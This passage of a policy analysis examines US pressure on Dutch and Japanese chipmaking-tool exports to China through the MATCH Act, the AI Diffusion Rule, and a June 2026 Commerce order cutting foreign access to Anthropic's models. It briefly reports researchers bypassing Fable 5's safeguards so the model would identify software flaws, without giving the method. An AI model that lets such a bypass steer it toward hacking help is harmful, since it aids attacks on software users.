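Now suppose B expects the hostile country to build its own machines soon, so B values a joint restriction at only $2 billion. B would lose $1 billion by restricting even if A restricted too, so it will refuse an agreement that A considers good for both. B would refuse because it thinks the policy is a mistake, not to exploit A. If A paid B $1.5 billion to join, each would gain $0.5 billion by its own estimate. A large enough fine would also make B restrict, but it would leave B worse off by its own estimate.

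American supporters of the MATCH Act mostly argue as if the allies were in the first situation, while the Dutch government and ASML mostly argue as if the allies were in the second.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The United States began by trying to persuade the Dutch government to restrict exports. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about what China could do with ASML's EUV machines, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS study of allied export law (Allen and Goldston, 2025). In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that continued exports would make it more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced weapons, and also mentioned the emphatic American request. Dutch officials therefore had their own security reasons to restrict exports, though American pressure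 clearly mattered too.

The 2023 controls followed a reported deal between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The two allies announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan began enforcing its rules only in July and the Netherlands in September. Chinese factories used the time to stockpile. In June and July 2023, China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

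The allied controls were also narrower. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, described three gaps to the Senate in February 2023:

- **Persons and services.** An American engineer needs a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even on a Japanese machine. A Japanese or Dutch engineer does not.
- **End users.** An American company needs a licence to sell SMIC even an unlisted part, because SMIC is on the Entity List. The allies placed no comparable restrictions on Chinese chip companies.
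- **End use.** The allies had no control aimed at Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools, so a Dutch or Japanese supplier could sell them parts that an American one could not.

Allen and Goldston trace these gaps to the purpose of the allies' laws. Allied rules on end uses and services mostly concern weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, and only the United States treats help with advanced chips as related to weapons of mass destruction. They add that American officials usually presume they will deny a licence for China, while Japan did not adopt that presumption and the Dutch decide case by case.

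A control that covers only listed goods leaving one country is easy to avoid. In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began to require licences for exporting certain chipmaking chemicals there. Japanese companies then made the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal and defeated the purpose of the control.

The allies have since narrowed their differences. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of two older ASML machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from Washington, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter that opposes the bill. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced licence requirements for more measuring and testing equipment. ASML therefore already needs Dutch permission to export many of the disputed machines, and much of the argument is about how readily the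 government grants it.

The Netherlands and Japan can control goods that are outside the Wassenaar lists, and both did so in 2023 under existing law. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, wrongly asserts that they cannot, but it is right that some of what Washington wants would require new legislation. Neither Dutch nor EU export law has end-user controls, so the Dutch government could not forbid a Dutch company to sell SMIC an unlisted part as easily as it could refuse every licence for a listed machine.

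### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the bill in April 2026. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said it would create "a level playing field" for American and allied toolmakers, according to The Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. Congress has revised the text several times. The two main public versions are the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which a House committee took up later that month.

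Under both bills, American officials first draw up two lists. One covers machines that China and other "countries of concern" can't yet make in comparable quality and volume. The Senate bill puts every DUV immersion machine on this list, whatever the officials find. These machines hold a film of water between the lens and the silicon wafer, which lets them print finer lines than other DUV machines. The other list covers Chinese factories, including those that make advanced chips and those of Chinese toolmakers.

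The bill then restricts exports in two ways. It would normally bar anyone from sending a listed machine anywhere in China, even to a factory that makes chips for washing machines. It would also normally bar sending a listed factory any item within the reach of US law, however ordinary. Under the foreign direct product rule and the bill's own definitions, a single chip made with American technology can bring a foreign machine within that reach. Both versions exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix.

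American diplomats would have a fixed period to persuade the supplier countries to adopt the same controls, or others with the same practical effect. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on exports from those countries.

| | House committee text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| What triggers US controls | An ally has not adopted matching controls | The same, and officials certify that diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would materially harm US security |
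| Licences for exports | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
| Servicing of machines in listed factories | Licence required | Licence required, with a policy of denial |
| Companies whose factories it covers | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US controls already apply | The same three, plus Huawei and Hua Hong |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the allies would have until 31 May under the Senate bill and until 29 August under the House text. The longest extensions would move these deadlines to 29 August and 28 October. A minister could change a licensing policy in that time, but a parliament would have very little time to create a new kind of export control.

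ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the House and Senate versions as identical in substance and different mainly in tone. That description fits the first House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), better than it fits the committee text. The first bill had the same 150-day deadline as the Senate version and the same policy of refusing licences for servicing. The committee text is more lenient on both points, though its trigger is more automatic.

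An ally could end the American controls by adopting matching ones. But if American officials later decided that the ally had weakened its controls, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. Under the House text, lenient "licensing administration policies or practices" would count as weakening. The Dutch government could therefore keep its own licensing system only if American officials approved of how it ran the system.

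### Servicing the machines already in China

Chinese factories already own many DUV machines, so a ban on new sales would affect them slowly, while a ban on servicing could affect them within months. The bill's definition of servicing covers installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote help.

According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese factories to maintain their tools, and some experts expect the tools to stop working within a year without those staff. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this work in advanced Chinese factories. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's permission to service its machines in China, but ChinaTalk's later article says ASML still services them.

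A ban may well not shut the factories down. The companies hire most of their field engineers in China, and those engineers could go to work for the factories directly. Unauthorised parts are common in the industry. Beijing RSLaser might supply replacements for the lasers that produce a DUV machine's light, which now usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A lithography veteran cited by Hindustan Times expects the machines to pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and learn from them.

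ChinaTalk judges that China could maintain or replace its etching and deposition tools but has no good replacement for an ASML lithography machine that breaks down permanently. Nobody seems to know how soon such breakdowns would happen.

### How the bill reached the defence package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to BillTrack50. Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion with the MATCH* that the committee dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep holes into very cold wafers. In June the sponsor filed similar wording with the House Rules Committee.

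On 12 November three House committee chairmen called on Congress to pass the measure through the annual defence bill, Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, and his trade minister had lobbied against the measure for months, and Germany had also objected, according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the measure to equipment for advanced chips.

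The lobbying achieved little beyond one concession. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach the bill to the final defence package, and the last committee chairman whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. Eastland reports that the bill will no longer ban companies outright from servicing restricted tools but will require them to get American permission. Both this provision and the eight-month deadline that Hindustan Times reports resemble the House text.

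As of 5 December the bill is not law. Congress still has to publish and pass the package, and the president has to sign it. Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Dutch trade minister has said that if the bill passes, his government will ask the administration not to enforce it.

### Who wants what

| Party | Position | What it has at stake | Source |
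|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors in Congress | Allies should match US controls, or Washington should impose them | China's military strength, and sales that American toolmakers lose to allied rivals | The Ripon Advance; Amuse on X |
| American toolmakers | Their trade association, SEMI, has asked senators to reconsider | Chinese sales, and equal terms with foreign rivals | Amuse on X |
| Dutch government | Each country decides its own export policy | ASML's business, and Chinese retaliation | Freedom Bunker; CSIS |
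| European Commission | Controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" | Its growing role in export policy | The Straits Times; CSIS |
| Japanese government | Has its own controls, without a presumption of denial | The Chinese sales of Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon | Allen and Goldston; CSIS |
| ASML | A ban would speed up Chinese competitors | About a fifth of its 2026 sales | Zhang |
| Chinese government | Countries that join the US controls will face consequences | Machines it can't yet make | Allen and Goldston |

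American toolmakers have mixed interests in the level playing field that the sponsors describe. Applied Materials gains if Tokyo Electron has to follow the same rules, but it loses if those rules become stricter for everyone. It also depends on China for a larger share of its revenue than ASML does. In October, SEMI, which represents toolmakers, joined two other business groups in warning the Senate that technical definitions written into law go out of date and that rigid rules would damage cooperation with allies.

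France has no toolmaker of ASML's size, but like Germany, Italy and Spain, it has used its power under EU law to adopt national export controls. An American right to overrule Dutch licensing decisions would therefore set a precedent for overruling French ones.

The Dutch have reason to fear Chinese retaliation. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure connected with the Affiliates Rule. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut Honda plants in Mexico, according to CSIS. In April 2026 Beijing combined its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in a single regulation. As in the invented example, allies share the security benefit of a restriction, but the Netherlands could suffer much of the economic harm alone. During a visit to Beijing on 25 November,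 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed."

### Whether there is leakage

Šefčovič's claim that there is "no leakage" through the EU's controls is defensible if he means only that goods on the EU's lists don't reach China illegally. The best evidence for this is that China still has no EUV machine in production.

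Few machines may be reaching China in breach of European controls, but the American complaint is mainly about legal sales. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. By one estimate, China now has at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. SMIC uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors.

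American toolmakers have also profited from sales to China. An investigation led by Moolenaar, which Amuse on X cites, found that Chinese state companies bought $26.2 billion of equipment from five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024, up from $9.5 billion two years earlier. Some of that growth was probably stockpiling by customers who expected tighter rules, and some of the added equipment went to factories that make ordinary chips.

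Supporters of the bill reply that the distinction between ordinary and advanced factories doesn't hold. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes their concern that Chinese companies buy tools for older factories and later move them to advanced ones. This is technically plausible because an immersion machine can print a car chip's circuits in a single exposure, or print much finer ones by exposing the same layer several times. A licensing officer in The Hague can't tell from the machine which it will be used for in three years.

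Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made this way, the share on each wafer that work, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Each working chip therefore takes twice as many wafers, and the repeated exposures take up still more machine time. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. If SMIC's chips can't get much better, its output depends heavily on how many machines it has. Further sales of DUV machines would then matter for Chinese AI, although opponents of the bill can take the low yield and Dai's view as evidence that the existing controls are enough.

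DUV machines also have many other uses. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines. Memory is a harder case because a ban would hurt both the wider market and China's AI industry. CXMT and YMTC rely on ASML's equipment, and memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, so CSIS warns that cutting these companies off would raise costs for computer makers and data centres everywhere. On the other hand, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory is one of the main limits on Huawei's output of AI chips, and CXMT might relieve it.

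### Whether a ban would only spur Chinese toolmakers

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that further restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. This is plausible because a factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk an inferior Chinese machine. If it is cut off from ASML, it has to buy the Chinese machine, and its engineers then help the supplier fix the faults. ASML meanwhile loses revenue that would have paid for research.

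Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking tools has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. But Beijing is creating much of the demand for local tools, as it has for Chinese chips. In December 2025 it told chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, so the ban would add less to that demand than the overall trend suggests.

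The effect of a ban also depends on the tool. In etching and deposition, Chinese companies are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, so a ban could quickly give them the rest of the market. In lithography, Chinese production meets only about 1% of the country's needs, according to CSIS, and Tom's Hardware reports that the most advanced machine from China's main lithography company is not confirmed to be in production use anywhere. A ban on lithography tools would leave Chinese factories short of machines for years, even if it raised morale among Chinese engineers.

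Dassen is probably right that the bill would spur innovation, but wrong if he means that this would be its only effect. He also speaks for a company that would lose a lot of money. Even so, his argument is a good reason to restrict only the machines that China isn't close to being able to make. The bill's test of whether China makes a comparable tool is a rough attempt at this, since both versions also cover long lists of equipment without applying the test.

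### Whether one ally may decide another's exports

A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country is responsible for its own national security and export policy, and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". But if a Dutch sale helps to arm an adversary of the United States, the US government has a legitimate interest in it, even if the Dutch government calls its export policy a national matter. That interest doesn't by itself give the US government the right to decide whether the sale goes ahead.

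The United States has its strongest claim over what it supplies. A country that has the right to refuse to sell a laser also has the right to sell it on condition that the buyer doesn't install it in a machine bound for SMIC. The Senate bill allows this method, which it calls restricting the end use of "essential components". ASML could in principle avoid the condition by finding another supplier. The claim is much weaker when it rests on one ordinary chip in a Dutch machine, because almost every advanced product contains such a chip, and the same reasoning would let Washington regulate nearly any export from any country.

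Europe has resisted such a claim before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies on their territory to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act is different because the United States has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and because only commercial interests are at stake for the allies this time. The first point is fair, but the second is doubtful, since a country that expects to lose critical minerals or car chips in retaliation has more at stake than one company's profits.

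The allies also rank threats differently. Freedom Bunker quotes the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, as arguing that Russia is Europe's main security problem and that European governments suspect Washington of being too accommodating towards Moscow. A Dutch minister who holds that view will value slowing China less, much as country B does in the example.

Members of Congress have a good argument for putting some pressure on allies. The sales figures suggest that the allies have let their companies gain from American restraint, and voluntary talks haven't stopped it. Where that is the problem, pressure can leave everyone better off. It is much harder to justify overruling a democratic ally that has weighed the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. The dispute over older machines seems to involve a good deal of both commercial opportunism and real disagreement.

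The Dutch politician Bart Groothuis also accuses Washington of double standards, because it wants to block European machines while letting American companies sell AI chips to China. The two policies can be consistent in theory, because a government can stop selling chips next year, but a machine sold today will go on making them for a decade or more. Still, it is awkward to ask the Dutch to give up their sales because of the danger while the US Treasury takes a 25% cut of Nvidia's. Eastland reports that another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would make the American position more consistent.

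Some American opponents object instead that the bill would leave the president less room to negotiate. In a hypothetical example from the newsletter Amuse on X, Jetten offers to stop servicing ASML's best machines at several advanced Chinese factories at once and to share intelligence about customers, in return for case-by-case licences for some older factories. That might serve American security better than a wider ban that takes effect later, but under the bill officials could accept it only if it had the same practical effect as the American controls. The newsletter's argument is mainly about protecting President Trump's freedom of action, but the objection would hold under any president, because a deadline that makes the threat more credible also leaves less room to accept a good offer.

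A statute would, however, give the allies some protection from American policy reversals. In November 2025 Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a deal with Beijing over rare earths. An ally that copies an American control risks losing sales and then seeing Washington bargain away its own version. The MATCH Act would make such a reversal much harder, at least for the five years that the House text would be in force.

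### Ways of agreeing on controls

The informal deal of 2023 had two advantages. The Dutch and Japanese announcements came only five months after the first American controls, and both governments could act without naming China. But the partners started enforcement on different dates, which allowed the stockpiling, and they never agreed on how strictly to judge licence applications. They also did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the allies have broken them.

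In 2024, BIS tried rewarding countries that adopted equivalent controls by exempting them from some American licence requirements. In Allen and Goldston's example, the December 2024 rules restricted South Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory to China, but left open an exemption if Seoul introduced its own controls. This approach is close to the logic of the MATCH Act, but it has no deadline and officials can adjust it to each country.

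Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, has so far done little to settle the dispute. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, and five months later its foreign minister promised in Beijing to fight the bill. The group may help with shared projects such as securing minerals, where every member gains. Export controls are harder because they require some members to give up sales for the benefit of all.

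A formal regime among the chip-producing states, like those CNAS and others have proposed, could deal with this directly. It would need a common control list, a common licensing policy and a single starting date, so that customers couldn't stockpile from whichever member imposed controls last. It could be small, because a handful of countries make nearly all the machines that matter. It could also compensate members for unequal losses. The Senate bill endorses "positive incentives" for allies and directs officials to assess them, but provides no money for them.

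The practical obstacles are considerable. The European Union can require a license for an export, but it can't stop a national government from approving every application. According to CSIS, BIS has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements and has cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments.

A regime would also have to bind the United States. A modern version of CoCom, with its rule of mutual consent, would give the Dutch and Japanese governments a vote on whether Nvidia may sell H200s to China, and the present White House seems very unlikely to accept that.

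## Controls that cut off allies' own access to chips and models

Besides the MATCH Act, which concerns what allies may sell to China, the US government has tried to limit which chips and AI models allies themselves can use. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have rationed advanced chips to most of the world, including 17 members of the European Union. In June 2026 it barred foreigners everywhere from using two of the best American AI models. It dropped both measures, the second within three weeks, but by then several allied leaders were asking whether they could safely depend on American AI.

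### Weaponised interdependence

In the 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how a state gains this kind of power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. For example, banks joined SWIFT, the system that carries payment messages between them, because other banks already used it, and each new member gave others more reason to join.

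A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. After 2001, for example, the United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Iran's banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012 because of Western sanctions.

Woodward and Rogoyski, who apply the theory to AI, write that using this power to coerce others gives them a reason to leave, and that repeated coercion speeds their exit. But leaving is hard. After Washington withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Britain, France and Germany set up their own payment channel for trade with Iran. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

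AI fits the theory imperfectly, because the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. A bank can't usefully leave SWIFT unless other banks leave too, whereas a company can change its AI model on its own. But the company may not find another model as good.

Surveillance has received less attention in the AI disputes, though it is possible there too. Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse, and has promised to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns. There is no public evidence that American officials have read an allied ministry's prompts. But *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that suspicion alone can drive customers away. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance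 of internet traffic. President Obama assured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries, and foreign customers began looking for other suppliers. Kerry recalls that the distrust outlasted the reforms that followed.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) gives the official purpose as protecting national security and foreign policy interests. More specifically, BIS wanted to make it easier for American companies to sell in important markets and harder for China to get the most advanced American AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models*. It sorted the world into three tiers:

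| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured partners | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | Mostly without a licence |
| Middle tier | Most other countries | Licences, with a quota for each country |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Almost none |

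Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) calls the national quotas unprecedented. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP through 2027, about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 22,000 of the newer B200s. By comparison, Woodward and Rogoyski describe a cluster of 100,000 processors as the normal unit of frontier computing in 2026. Malta and Poland had the same quota. Small orders didn't count towards it, and data-centre operators vetted by BIS had separate limits. A government could get its quota doubled by aligning its export controls with Washington's.

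Ten EU members were favoured partners. The other 17 were in the middle tier: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle tier. They were the 14 of those EU states that belong to the alliance, plus Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Türkiye.

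Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania objected that the rule risked "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market", according to Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a German company moving servers to its Warsaw office would have been re-exporting them under American law and could have needed a licence. An investor choosing between Berlin and Warsaw for a large data centre would have had a reason to choose Berlin.

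The best defence of the middle tier is that chips sold to those countries could be diverted to China. Smugglers buy wherever the checks are weakest, so controls on China alone can be evaded through many other countries. A quota limits how much can leak through any one country, even if nobody there catches the smugglers. But it also limits honest buyers, and it's hard to believe that Portugal, which was in the middle tier, posed so much more risk than Spain, which wasn't.

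American critics mostly worried about lost customers. Seven Republican senators warned that the tiers were too complicated and could drive allies to Chinese suppliers, as did Nvidia and Oracle, which both had sales at stake. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before the quotas took effect, so no one can know how many buyers would have turned to Huawei.

### The order of 12 June 2026

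On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

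The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, some in the middle of a task. Anthropic's older models kept working.

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in this one: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence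 services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The Commerce Department also had to treat using a model as an export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the model's weights would be fairly ordinary export law but would hardly affect customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on using the model over a network would affect them, but export law had not traditionally covered such use. Rozenshtein still considers the legal basis plausible, since some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

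On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the approved organisations were all American. A Commerce spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI while protecting its security. Fable 5 remained restricted for everyone until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

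In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, DW reports. It also promised to give American officials earlier access to its most capable models before release. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the two sides settled the matter in private letters and published no standard for when the government would act again. Commerce can still withdraw access, according to an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

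### How dangerous the models were

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's account. As Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious weakness, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable.

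Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor flaws that other publicly available models could also find. It later tested several models, including some of its own weaker ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could reproduce what Fable 5 had done. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that it said blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

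Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale. The administration was already fighting the company over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without limits, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But hostility toward Anthropic doesn't fully explain the order, because OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request later that month.

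Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence about the bypass. If it is accurate, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did little to keep that ability from China. The government may also have worried about Mythos. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it, but Commerce has published no evidence for this.

### How allies responded

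European governments had little access to Mythos even before the order, at first by Anthropic's choice. When Anthropic previewed the model in April, the partners it named were 12 American technology companies. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The British government's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access shortly before Washington issued its order.

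Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that he also called the episode a further reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, similarly said that countries needed to "build out and diversify" and that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

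Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was more ambivalent. He acknowledged Washington's fear that others could use the models to attack the United States or its allies, but called the reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI on last day*. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment.

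The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reports that several delegations asked Lutnick for wider access at the G7 summit, which Macron was hosting that week. They discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Supporters presented it as a way to stay ahead of China, according to The National (2026). On 17 June Macron said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

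The scheme had produced little by late September. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the phrase "trusted partners" for a list with no foreign organisation on it. When NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, allies raised the question only in the corridors, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that ENISA did not receive Mythos 5 until September, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Washington wasn't responsible for all of the delay, because ENISA and Anthropic had also spent months negotiating what kind of access the agency would get.

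The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it did not receive Mythos 5.1. Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the British institute tests them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation as "because they're American companies". That may be a reason for American officials to see the models, but it is a weak reason to make the British wait. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

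Allies have not left the American system, though some are preparing for the possibility of losing access to it. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in late June, while the restrictions were still in force. CEPA, a Washington think tank, asserts that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and some surely are. But the sovereign AI plans can't all be a reaction to the order, since the Commission and Canada had already announced theirs earlier in June. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer that sells to governments seeking independence, told Axios that they would work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't".

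### Building models or bargaining for access

"Sovereign AI" can mean anything from running a foreign model on domestic servers to training a domestic model. Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 such projects. After the June order, European researchers disagreed about which version to pursue.

Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and operate its own capable models, since Washington could switch off American ones at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a reference to the aircraft maker that European governments built up to compete with Boeing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe had no chance of matching Mythos or Fable. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

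Röttger is probably right about the frontier. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has around 550,000, more than all the planned gigafactories together. European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that Mistral, France's leading developer, had fallen far behind over the previous two years.

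Building data centres at home also leaves Europe dependent on American chips, which the Diffusion Rule was meant to ration. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding that about 70% of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American.

But contracts also have a serious weakness. Anthropic's customers generally had no contractual remedy in June, because the company was obeying the law, and a promise from Anthropic can't bind the Commerce Department. An ally would need a promise from the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it should include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if Washington breaks it. Washington would want something in return, such as the limits the United Arab Emirates accepted on its cooperation with China. The Commission said in July that its own legislation was not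 up for negotiation.

The two approaches work better together. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open-weight or licensed models for a government's most sensitive work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. These models would be weaker than the best American ones, but good enough for much routine cyber defence, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code. A government with that fallback could also bargain harder, because losing access to the American models would hurt it less.

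### Whether AI is like satellite navigation

Europe faced a similar choice over GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the parallel with AI close, because allies can never fully trust an owner's assurance when the owner could withdraw it.

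The comparison with Galileo explains well why allies want an alternative, although Galileo's supporters also wanted the industrial business. It is less useful for judging whether allies can build one, because satellite navigation changed fairly little while Europe caught up between 1999, when the European Commission proposed Galileo, and 2016, when the system began offering services. The cost of training a frontier model, by contrast, has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued, matching the leaders would cost about 80 times as much after five years.

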